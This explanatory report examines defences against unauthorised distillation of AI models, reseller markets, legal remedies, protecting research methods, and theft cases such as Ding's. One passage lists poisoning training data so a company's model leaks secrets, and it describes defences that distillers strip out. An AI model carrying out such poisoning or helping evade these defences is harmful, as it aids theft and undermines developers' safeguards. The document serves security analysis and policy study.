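A higher γ gives the weaker model more influence, which reduces the probability of tokens that only the teacher would choose. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the time to generate an answer relative to an undefended teacher. MATH is a harder set of problems than GSM8K.

| Test | Defence | Teacher | Student, ordinary training | Student, weighted traces | Time |
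|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9 |
| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6 |
| MATH | None | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1.0 |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9 |
| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3 |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's score by 5 points, the ordinary student's by 23, and the more selective student's by only 5. Against the more selective student, the developer would therefore have degraded its own model about as much as the distiller's, while nearly tripling the time to produce each answer.

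Libon and colleagues used even simpler methods. In their experiments, antidistillation sampling cut the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. Deleting repeated passages from the traces reversed much of the student's loss. Asking again when an answer was wrong, with a budget of twice as many queries as problems, almost completely restored the student's accuracy at the three weakest of five settings. At the stronger settings, a distiller could recover nearly all of the loss with no more queries than an honest customer would need to get correct answers. Letting the distiller choose the first word of each answer added about 5 percentage points, so Anthropic's removal of that option has some value.

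Javaheri and colleagues then added reinforcement learning to the student's training, which they believe a serious distiller would do anyway. They applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower strengths, the student ended up almost as good as one trained on unaltered traces. It also did better than a student trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the altered traces were still worth collecting. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, and it also made the teacher useless to customers.

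These experiments used small models and school or competition mathematics, where distillers can easily check answers. The defence might hold up better on tasks without a clear answer. Newer methods may also be more robust. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) corrupts the style of the traces, and its defence still worked after an automatic paraphraser replaced words and reordered sentences. That paraphraser is older and weaker than the language models a distiller would now use to rewrite traces.

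### Watermarks

A watermark may help a developer prove that its model was distilled, though it does not prevent distillation. The developer makes the model slightly favour certain tokens or associations chosen with a secret key. A student model trained on enough of its answers may acquire the same bias.

Suppose the key marks half of all tokens as favoured, and ordinary text uses them 50% of the time. In 10,000 tokens, an unrelated model would use about 5,000 favoured ones on average, with a standard deviation of 50 if the choices are independent. If a suspected student uses 5,200, or 52%, no reader would notice the difference, but the excess is four standard deviations, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests.

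A distiller can try to remove the watermark by rewriting the text. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) describes testing this by paraphrasing the answers and by translating them into French and back. Neither method requires the secret key or access to the detector. Javaheri and colleagues warn that watermarks based on subtle patterns of words often fail when someone rephrases the text.

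Watermarks work better when they are part of the text's meaning. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports a watermark that remained detectable in the student model after three attempts to remove it. Paraphrasing made it easier to detect, probably because the new wording reinforced the association. It is less clear whether such a watermark would survive extensive reinforcement learning, since Javaheri and colleagues knew of no earlier tests of distillation defences that included such training.

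Even a reliable watermark shows only that a model learned from certain text, not who obtained that text or how. DeepSeek has already attributed traces of OpenAI's models in its training data to answers that other people had posted on the web. A different mark for each customer would make that excuse harder to defend, but the mark might identify only a reseller.

### Resellers and bought conversations

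Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that distillers most often used to set up false accounts. These checks also slow access for real students and small companies. Toner told the Senate that AI companies must balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

A company can pass these checks and then sell its access to someone else. According to Computer Weekly, OpenAI has described networks of unauthorised resellers as part of "a maturing ecosystem" for distillation. CNAS found that the leading reseller of access to Claude on Chinese shopping platforms had completed more than 50,000 transactions. Another reseller lists "ban cost" among its ordinary business expenses. An occupant of one Beijing office building told The Information that six of its roughly 30 tenants were selling access to Claude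 (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*).

Developers could find more of these networks by sharing information. A campaign that looks small to each of three companies may be obvious in their combined records. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helps its members exchange information, but xAI was not a member as of June 2026.

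Companies are cautious about sharing more because exchanging information with competitors risks breaking antitrust rules, and the Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may disclose about their customers. CNAS wants the US government to confirm that companies may share account details, network addresses and hashes of suspicious prompts. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, so two companies can find matching prompts without revealing them. Changing one word of a prompt changes the whole of an ordinary hash, so the companies would need a kind that can also match similar prompts.

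These measures don't help much when a distiller buys conversations that other people have already had. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) suggests that direct attacks may be fairly simple to stop but that these purchases are much harder to deal with. The original customers asked real questions at a normal pace from real accounts. Resellers are a natural source because some can see the prompts and answers that pass through their systems. In 2023, the Berkeley researchers showed how easy it could be to get other people's conversations when they collected about 50,000 ChatGPT conversations from a public website. However, the buyer can't choose the questions, so this route is less useful for copying a particular skill.

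### What the law can do

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use give them a clear right to close a distiller's account. Getting compensation is harder, because the company has to identify the customer behind a false name and then enforce a judgment abroad. The terms also bind only those who agreed to them, so they may not apply to a developer that bought conversations from someone else.

Criminal law provides stronger grounds for action against false accounts. CNAS thinks using them may be wire fraud and a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against unauthorised access to computers. These laws cover how someone obtained a model's answers, and do not make training on them a crime. Enforcement is possible but slow. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam,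 Iran and Britain. Their customers had used the service to make sexual deepfakes, which is much easier to condemn than collecting training data.

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns in a memo to federal agencies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He promised to help American companies defend themselves and to hold foreign distillers accountable. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify, punish and deter unauthorised distillation. Committee approval does not make the bill law, and neither the memo nor the September advisory imposes a penalty.

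Export controls are poorly suited to preventing distillation. The Commerce Department can put a company on its Entity List, which requires sellers to obtain a licence before supplying it with controlled goods or technology. But as of June 2026, the department did not count answers from an API as controlled items. A listed reseller would face more scrutiny, but an American company might still be able to sell it API access legally.

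CNAS therefore recommended that the president declare a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The government could then forbid American companies to provide AI services to named distillers. It would freeze resellers' assets first, and Chinese developers' assets only if they continued. These sanctions would seriously threaten companies with foreign investors and customers, though a reseller can reopen under another name. On 23 November, Feldman (2026) was still urging Washington to use its existing tools against resellers, in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*. China could also respond to tougher sanctions with the countermeasures its commerce ministry threatened in September.

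### The case against stronger measures

Distillation is an ordinary research method, and broad rules against it could do harm. The Allen Institute for AI used it to develop Olmo 3, and OpenAI sells tools for it. Large companies can distil their own models or negotiate permission, while universities and start-ups depend more on what they can get through an API. A law that treated any heavy use of another model's outputs as suspicious would therefore protect the largest developers from smaller American competitors as well as from Chinese ones. CNAS limits its definition to unauthorised access on behalf of foreign adversaries. This avoids some of the harm if courts and agencies keep to it.

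The threat of distillation also reduces transparency, because it gives developers reasons to hide traces and token probabilities, which outside researchers use to study how models behave. Savani and colleagues designed their defence partly to weaken those reasons, but it has not held up.

A weak defence can also do harm by appearing to work. Libon and colleagues fear that companies and regulators will rely on methods that have passed only easy tests, and neglect better ones. They want anyone who claims that a defence works to state how many queries the attacker could make, how many different prompts it had, and which features of the API it could use.

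### What stops distillation and what makes it dearer

A developer can reliably stop customers from distilling an ability only by not selling it. Claude Fable 5 refuses questions about cybersecurity, and Javaheri and colleagues report that this stopped a rival developer from using it to improve its own model's hacking skills. Keeping a whole model for internal use would protect more, but the developer would lose the revenue and customers would lose the benefits. Withholding a narrow and dangerous skill may be reasonable, but withholding general reasoning or programming would mean giving up the business, because customers pay mostly for those abilities. Refusals also have to withstand jailbreaks, and they don't prevent distillation of similar abilities from another company's model.

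The other measures make distillation slower or more expensive. The added expense is probably too small to matter to a large developer. A defence that doubled the number of exchanges distillers needed would raise the highest of the earlier cost estimates for the campaigns in Anthropic's February disclosure from $6 million to $12 million. The increase would matter more to a small company or a criminal group.

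These measures may do more good by delaying distillers than by raising their costs. Closing accounts, pursuing resellers and sharing indicators can interrupt a campaign just as the developer running it needs the data, and one source attributed part of the delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5 to better American safeguards. Such delays are valuable if the aim is to preserve a lead of several months, but to keep a dangerous ability out of careless hands for good, developers would have to withhold it altogether.

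## Published methods, open weights and staff movement

A company that cannot distil a leading developer's model can still read the developer's papers, download a model that someone else has published, or hire an engineer who worked on the developer's model. None of this requires a fake account, and most of it is legal.

### Why know-how leaks more easily than weights

In March 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a finding about how to divide a fixed amount of training computation between model size and training text. Developers had been building ever larger models without giving them much more text to learn from. DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat the company's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but had trained on only 300 billion tokens, using about the same amount of computation. The finding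 implied that developers should use about 20 tokens of text for every parameter. Limits on outgoing data would not have helped DeepMind keep this rule secret, because anyone who had heard it could repeat it in conversation.

Other insights take tens of thousands of lines of code to carry out, which makes them harder to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain in their RAND report on algorithmic insights that the risk also depends on how many employees need an insight for their work, how many places it is stored in, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. After OpenAI released o1, for example, every competitor knew that long reasoning before an answer improved results. They found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. The transformer is probably the most valuable insight of all, but it could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

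RAND lists 44 ways of stealing insights, 38 of which come from its earlier list for weights. The six additions are former employees, conversations designed to draw out secrets, surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a company's own model later copies secrets to a less secure place. Some of the older attacks are also more serious for insights than for weights. A hidden microphone is of little direct use for stealing trillions of weights, but it could easily record someone explaining the Chinchilla rule.

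The experts RAND consulted worried most about people. AI researchers like to discuss their work, and at a conference dinner they may not realise which details their employer considers secret. The experts thought even amateurs could succeed through exposed passwords, badly configured systems or former employees, since these attacks rely more on the defender's mistakes than the attacker's skill.

Internal AI tools are a newer source of leaks. For example, a coding assistant that can search all of a company's code may suggest a secret technique to an engineer who has no permission to see it.

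### What protecting methods would demand

RAND's main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing the work so that each person learns only what they need. One team might know how the company cleans its training data and another how it rewards the model during reinforcement learning. A spy or a careless employee could then give away one of these methods but not both.

The insight security levels (ISLs) match the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights, and each builds on the one below. ISL1 and ISL2 consist mostly of good ordinary practice, including an informal rule that teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. Many frontier developers may already do this much. The higher levels would change how researchers work:

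| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What researchers would notice |
|---|---|---|
| ISL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Lists of who may know what, codewords, no personal devices or memory sticks, monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| ISL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Networks cut off from the internet, soundproof rooms, two-person access to the most sensitive work, rules on travel and social media |
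| ISL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | No remote work, isolated facilities, vetting to government standards, possibly living quarters on site |

At ISL4 the operating system enforces the barriers between compartments, so even an administrator in one compartment cannot read another's files. Employees must report certain relationships. They must also take holidays, partly because irregularities often surface when the person who usually runs a system is away. The company may also plant false details to trace leaks. At ISL5 nobody may belong to more than one of the most secret compartments. This rule is particularly awkward in AI research, because progress often comes from combining ideas about data, architecture and training.

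Rapid hiring makes compartments harder to maintain, because someone has to vet each new employee and decide what they need to know. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that AI laboratories' headcount has grown by about 140% a year since ChatGPT appeared. A company growing at that rate goes from 1,000 employees to 2,400 in a year, so at least 58% of its staff have been there for less than twelve months.

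RAND based the levels on a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended, another ten contributed in writing, and the researchers interviewed eight experts in more depth. The experts judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and which defences would work, and RAND adjusted the levels where the defences looked too weak or too strong for the attacker. Nobody tested the levels in a working company.

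The panel leaned heavily towards security, with three specialists in human spying by RAND's count, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety. This may have influenced the emphasis on spies, and it left few people who could say from experience how the restrictions would affect research. Experts from the intelligence world mostly considered shielded rooms and similar measures essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. RAND did not estimate how much harm the theft of any particular insight would do, and left companies to decide which ones to protect. It also accepted that a company might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its methods.

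### What a year of better methods is worth

RAND's figure of a halving in training compute about every eight months comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which put the interval at 8.4 months. In a year, better methods would therefore reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of

2^(12 / 8.4) ≈ 2.7

The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a yearly factor of 6.3 down to 1.8.

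Suppose a follower has a fixed number of chips and needs 90 days to train a model to a certain level. With a year's worth of new methods, it would need about 33 days, with an uncertainty range of 14 to 50. Alternatively, it could train for 90 days again and get a model that would previously have taken about 240 days.

A single insight is worth much less. The design change behind Kimi K3 that saved 20% of training compute is worth a little under three months of progress at the average rate.

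A follower with fixed hardware falls behind even with free access to methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year. Combined with better methods, this multiplies the leader's effective compute by about 13 each year. A follower that learns every new method but buys no chips therefore falls behind by a factor of about five each year, compared with about 13 if it learns no new methods either.

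Newer research suggests that a small follower gains less than the average implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many of the measured gains depend on the scale of training. According to its extrapolations, two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch from LSTMs, an older network design, to transformers, and the rebalancing of model size and data that Chinchilla introduced. Both save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Some of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of new ideas may therefore have come from using the same few ideas in larger training runs.

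If this is right, it weakens the case for secrecy, at least for those years. Google published the transformer and DeepMind published the Chinchilla result, so a thief didn't need to steal the two most valuable insights of the period.

Other newer work does not settle the question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checked its estimates by looking for models that matched an earlier model's abilities with less compute, but it had too little data to test whether the gains depend on scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares the rate of progress in training with the rate at which the price of running models has fallen. The two rates are close once the effect of cheaper hardware is removed, which supports the rough size of the 2024 estimate.

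That estimate covers only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which uses ordinary text. It leaves out reinforcement learning and the other later stages that produced reasoning models, so it may understate what a developer's unpublished methods are worth in 2026.

### From open papers to selective ones

Until 2022, leading developers published most of their important methods. Google researchers described the transformer in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the following year. Papers also spread training from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published an early version in 2017. In March 2022, OpenAI showed how to apply the method to GPT-3. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the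 original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

OpenAI published this method eight months before it released ChatGPT, which relied on the same approach. Competitors that wanted to build their own chatbots therefore already had the method.

Openness declined sharply in March 2023, when OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method. The report did give test results and discuss risks. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for the omissions. The decision fits Karnofsky's advice to publish fewer breakthroughs, though commercial interest alone would explain it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some important papers on generative AI by six months.

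OpenAI also said little about how it built o1, released in September 2024. It disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning and that the model did better when it had longer to reason, but it did not publish the recipe. This held competitors back only briefly. DeepSeek had described its own reinforcement learning method in a paper in February 2024, and in January 2025 it showed with R1 how much the method could achieve. Within days, researchers at Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect in a small model that learned a number game, using less than $30 of computing power. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3, published in May 2025, names DeepSeek's method.

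These cases suggest that secrecy protects details better than ideas. OpenAI could not hide that reasoning models worked, so others knew which line of research to pursue. It probably did protect many smaller discoveries about data and training, but outsiders cannot know how many.

By 2026 the leading American developers were publishing long reports on their models' abilities and risks, with little detail on how they had built the models. Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, published more of their methods, often together with the weights.

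### Open weights

Meta had meant LLaMA for approved researchers, but within five months of the leak it released a successor to almost everyone. Later open-weight models grew quickly:

| Model | Developer | Release | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Meta, United States | July 2023 | 70 billion |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral, France | December 2023 | 47 billion |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta, United States | July 2024 | 405 billion |
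| R1 | DeepSeek, China | January 2025 | 671 billion |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot, China | July 2025 | 1 trillion |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, United States | August 2025 | 117 billion |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion |

The largest model in the table has 40 times as many parameters as Llama 2, released three years earlier. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but R1, an open-weight model, had already come close to a leading closed model in mathematics.

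Nobody has a reason to steal published weights, because anyone can download them legally and for free. Theft makes sense only before the release, or if the developer has kept back a different version, such as one without safety training. A company that publishes some models can still have good reason to guard others. OpenAI, for example, released the weights of gpt-oss-120b but not those of its best models.

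In his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited weak security as a reason to release models. He wrote that keeping models closed would not stop China from getting them, because its spies were skilled, a model fits on a thumb drive and most technology companies were poorly protected. On this view, because small companies, universities and allies will not steal models, they are the ones mainly disadvantaged when models are closed.

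This is a fair criticism of developers that stay closed and neglect security, but it does not show that release is harmless. A stolen copy may stay inside one intelligence agency, while anyone can get a published one, including people no state would give it to. The argument also gets weaker as security improves. Zuckerberg became more cautious, writing in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

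### People who change employers

California, where several leading developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. AI researchers there move often, and many know one another. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper all eventually left Google, several to start AI companies. In 2025 Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for a new laboratory, offering some of them very large pay packages.

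Skilled people also move between countries. In 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, hired Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, to lead work on its models, and Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI. But China does not depend on such moves. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half of those with known histories had studied and worked only in China.

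An engineer who changes employers may legally take general skill and experience to the new job, but not the former employer's documents or trade secrets. This distinction is hard to apply in practice because, as RAND warns, former employees may not recognise which parts of their knowledge are proprietary.

xAI's lawsuits show where American courts draw the line. In the summer of 2025 eight engineers and executives left the company in quick succession, and nearly all of them joined OpenAI, according to Courthouse News. xAI accused OpenAI of using them to obtain its secrets. Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed* lists the allegations: two had taken source code before leaving, two had kept work chats on their own devices, and one had tried without success to get information on hiring and data centres after moving to OpenAI.

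Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had not alleged that OpenAI itself had committed misconduct or that the employees had used stolen secrets there. A revised complaint failed for good in June. The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026) reports that xAI had focused on a presentation by Xuechen Li, an engineer OpenAI was recruiting. Lin ruled that asking candidates about their previous work is routine and that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets.

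This protects ordinary hiring, but it does not rule out that secrets left xAI. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that without deep access to the accused company's systems and development history, it may be impossible to tell whether stolen code contributed to a model's abilities. A company that cannot get that access may be unable to prove its case even if it is right.

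### Cases of alleged or proven theft

xAI's separate suit against Li concerns taking files. The company says Li uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's claim that Li resigned three days after selling about $7 million of company shares, and later admitted the theft in writing with a lawyer present. In September 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Li to return confidential material and list every device and account where any of it had been stored. OpenAI withdrew its job offer and says Li never worked there. Li denies wrongdoing, and the case was still active in June 2026.

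The evidence is firmer in the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who was convicted. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, while working at Google. The documents described Google's AI chips, the network hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of them work together as a supercomputer. During this period Ding was discussing a senior job at one Chinese technology company and founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology.

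A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters (2026), *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). In September Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay almost $190,000 in restitution (Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He has appealed. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with Ding (Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret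 theft*).

The case shows that an employee of a large and experienced company could copy sensitive documents for almost a year, but not that anyone in China gained much from them. Ding's lawyer told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The documents dealt mainly with computing infrastructure, and turning them into a working supercomputer would have taken a lot of money and skilled staff. RAND cites an indictment that matches this case under former employees, but Ding copied the documents while still employed, so better checks on departing staff would have come too late to prevent it.

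Outsiders can also steal know-how. In 2023, a hacker broke into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology. According to The New York Times, which revealed the intrusion, OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and it told its staff and board but not the public because no customer data had been stolen. Strong protection for the weights would not have prevented the theft, because the details were in ordinary conversations.

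| Case | What left the company | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Design details from staff discussions | Press report based on people familiar with the matter |
| Google and Ding, 2022–2023 | More than 2,000 pages on chips, networking and supercomputer software | Conviction for trade-secret theft, under appeal |
| xAI and Li, 2025 | The company's entire source code | Allegation, which Li denies |
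| xAI and other former staff, 2025 | Source code and work chats | Allegations in a suit against OpenAI that the court dismissed |

As far as is publicly known, neither the 2023 intrusion nor the Ding case involved model weights. Developers failed to protect source code, research and other know-how, which the broader advice of 2022 and 2023 also covered. But four known cases are too few to show which kind of theft is most common, especially since the most skilled thieves would not have been detected.

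### Whether developers should keep their methods secret

The main argument for secrecy is that careful developers need their lead. If a year of better methods is worth a factor of 2.7 in compute, a developer that publishes everything makes its competitors' chips almost three times as useful. Secrecy may also limit misuse. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out techniques applied after the main training, because these are cheap enough for a small group to use on an open-weight model. Publication also can't be undone, whereas a developer that keeps a method secret can still publish it later if it proves harmless.

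However, secrecy makes it harder to find out whether AI is safe. University researchers can't look for flaws in a training method they have never seen. When people disputed whether DeepSeek had copied OpenAI, peer reviewers could at least judge whether DeepSeek's training method was plausible, because DeepSeek had published it. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 would not have allowed a similar check.

The strictest measures could also discourage warnings from inside a company. If managers review their employees' publications and social media posts, they can suppress embarrassing facts as easily as dangerous ones. From ISL2 upwards, RAND recommends protecting whistleblowers, but a company that wants to silence its critics may apply that protection narrowly.

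Strict security also makes recruitment harder, because researchers build their reputations on published work and many would hesitate to accept limits on their travel and social lives. The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that strong protection would be effective and very costly, but disagreed about whether it was worth it. A developer that loses its best researchers to a more open competitor may give away more knowledge than it would have by publishing.

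Developers cannot simply publish safety research and keep everything else secret, because the two overlap. Researchers developed training from human feedback to make AI systems do what people intend, and it also made chatbots far more useful and commercially valuable. RAND takes no position on which insights a developer should share.

The case for secrecy is strongest for methods that few people know, that leave no visible trace in the product, and that others are unlikely to discover soon. Measures up to ISL3 look reasonable for such methods, since defence contractors and other regulated companies already follow similar ones. ISL4 or ISL5 is much harder to justify for a whole research company when competitors may find the same idea within months.

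Delaying publication is a compromise with smaller drawbacks. At the average rate of progress, a six-month delay would mean that a competitor that learned only from papers needed about 1.6 times as much compute to get the same results, and outside researchers could still examine the method eventually.

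## What stolen weights give that distillation does not

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, stolen weights give a thief an immediate capability, while stolen methods give the capacity to build. Someone who learned how to train models from human feedback before OpenAI and DeepMind published the method would not have gained a model to run right away, but could have made all their own later models much more useful.

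Distillation falls between the two. It produces a working model, but usually only after months of effort. It reveals what the teacher model can do, but not how its developer trained it.

### The routes compared

| | Stolen weights | Unauthorised distillation | Open-weight download | Methods, from papers, spies or new staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The whole model | The abilities the distiller asked about, often weaker | Whatever the developer published | No model |
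| Time until usable | Days or weeks | Months | Days | Months, including a training run |
| Hardware | Enough to run the model | Enough to train and run a student | Enough to run the model | Enough to train a new model |
| Reaches unreleased models | Yes | No | No | Yes, but only their methods |
| Safeguards | The thief can remove them | The student may never learn them | The user can remove them | The recipient decides |
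| Help with the next model | Some, since weights reveal some methods | Little | Some, especially if the developer also publishes its methods | A lot |

A distilled copy can be better than a stolen one only in the hardware it needs. A thief has to run the model at the size its developer chose, which may take dozens of specialised chips, while a distiller can choose a small student. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier models from a year earlier or less. But small students lose some of the teacher's abilities. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities, and notes that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

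### Abilities that developers do not sell

A thief, unlike a distiller, also gets the skills that the model normally refuses to use. This matters most for the dangerous abilities that worried the early advisers.

UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, examined Kimi K3 in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which is running arbitrary code on the target. The most capable American models, tested with their safeguards switched off, achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

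Kimi K3 did much better on general tests. Of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). One possible explanation for the difference, given in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, is that Moonshot trained the model largely on Claude's answers, and Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. Kimi K3 would then have had few examples of advanced hacking to copy.

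This is plausible, but Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking. A rival can also develop the missing skill itself. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, was worse than Kimi K3 on the same test. GLM-5.3 followed in August and was far better at hacking, although Z.ai said it had kept the same base model and changed only the later training, as noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports. Refusing to answer dangerous questions therefore slows a distiller down, but a competent developer can still reach the same ability by other means.

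### How far the followers trail

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date when the world's best model was not significantly better. Open-weight models trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

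The phrase "not significantly better" makes this a generous test. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the results, and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead at least 5% of the time. On a stricter test, where the open model had to score higher outright, the average gap was six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so on the stricter test Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind.

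Even six months may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. Leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released, which no outside index can include.

Other researchers have used different comparisons. *How far behind are open models?* looks separately at eight private and nine public benchmarks. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb matches each record-setting open model with the earliest proprietary model that has the same score on an index from the company Artificial Analysis. A separate comparison by Epoch AI covers Chinese models, whether open or not.

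Two analyses deal only with hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AISI gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's index made up of hacking benchmarks.

| Source | Followers | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Open-weight | General index | 2–3.5 |
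| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Open-weight | General index | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese | General index | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Open-weight | Hacking | 6–7 |

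Most of the figures fall between three and ten months. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so by its tests open models were catching up at hacking. On the general index, however, the gap had grown slightly from three months, its average between January 2023 and October 2025.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability between two models, because the leaders do not improve at a steady rate. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026, 9 points above GPT-5, which was eight months older. By November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, 15 points higher still, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A follower four months behind in November was therefore probably further behind in ability than one four months behind in April.

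### Why distillation alone cannot explain the lag

Followers learn from the leaders in several ways, and they also do their own research. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. Epoch AI cites this as an example of how quickly others can rebuild something once they know it is possible. Even a company that knew a competitor's whole method on launch day might need three months for the training run. A lag of several months would therefore be unsurprising even if nobody distilled anything.

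The followers' shortage of computing power has the opposite effect. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

A rough calculation shows why the effects are hard to separate. The leaders' effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips, grows about thirteenfold a year. A company with a tenth of the leaders' compute and equally good methods would be behind by

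12 × log 10 / log 13 ≈ 11 months

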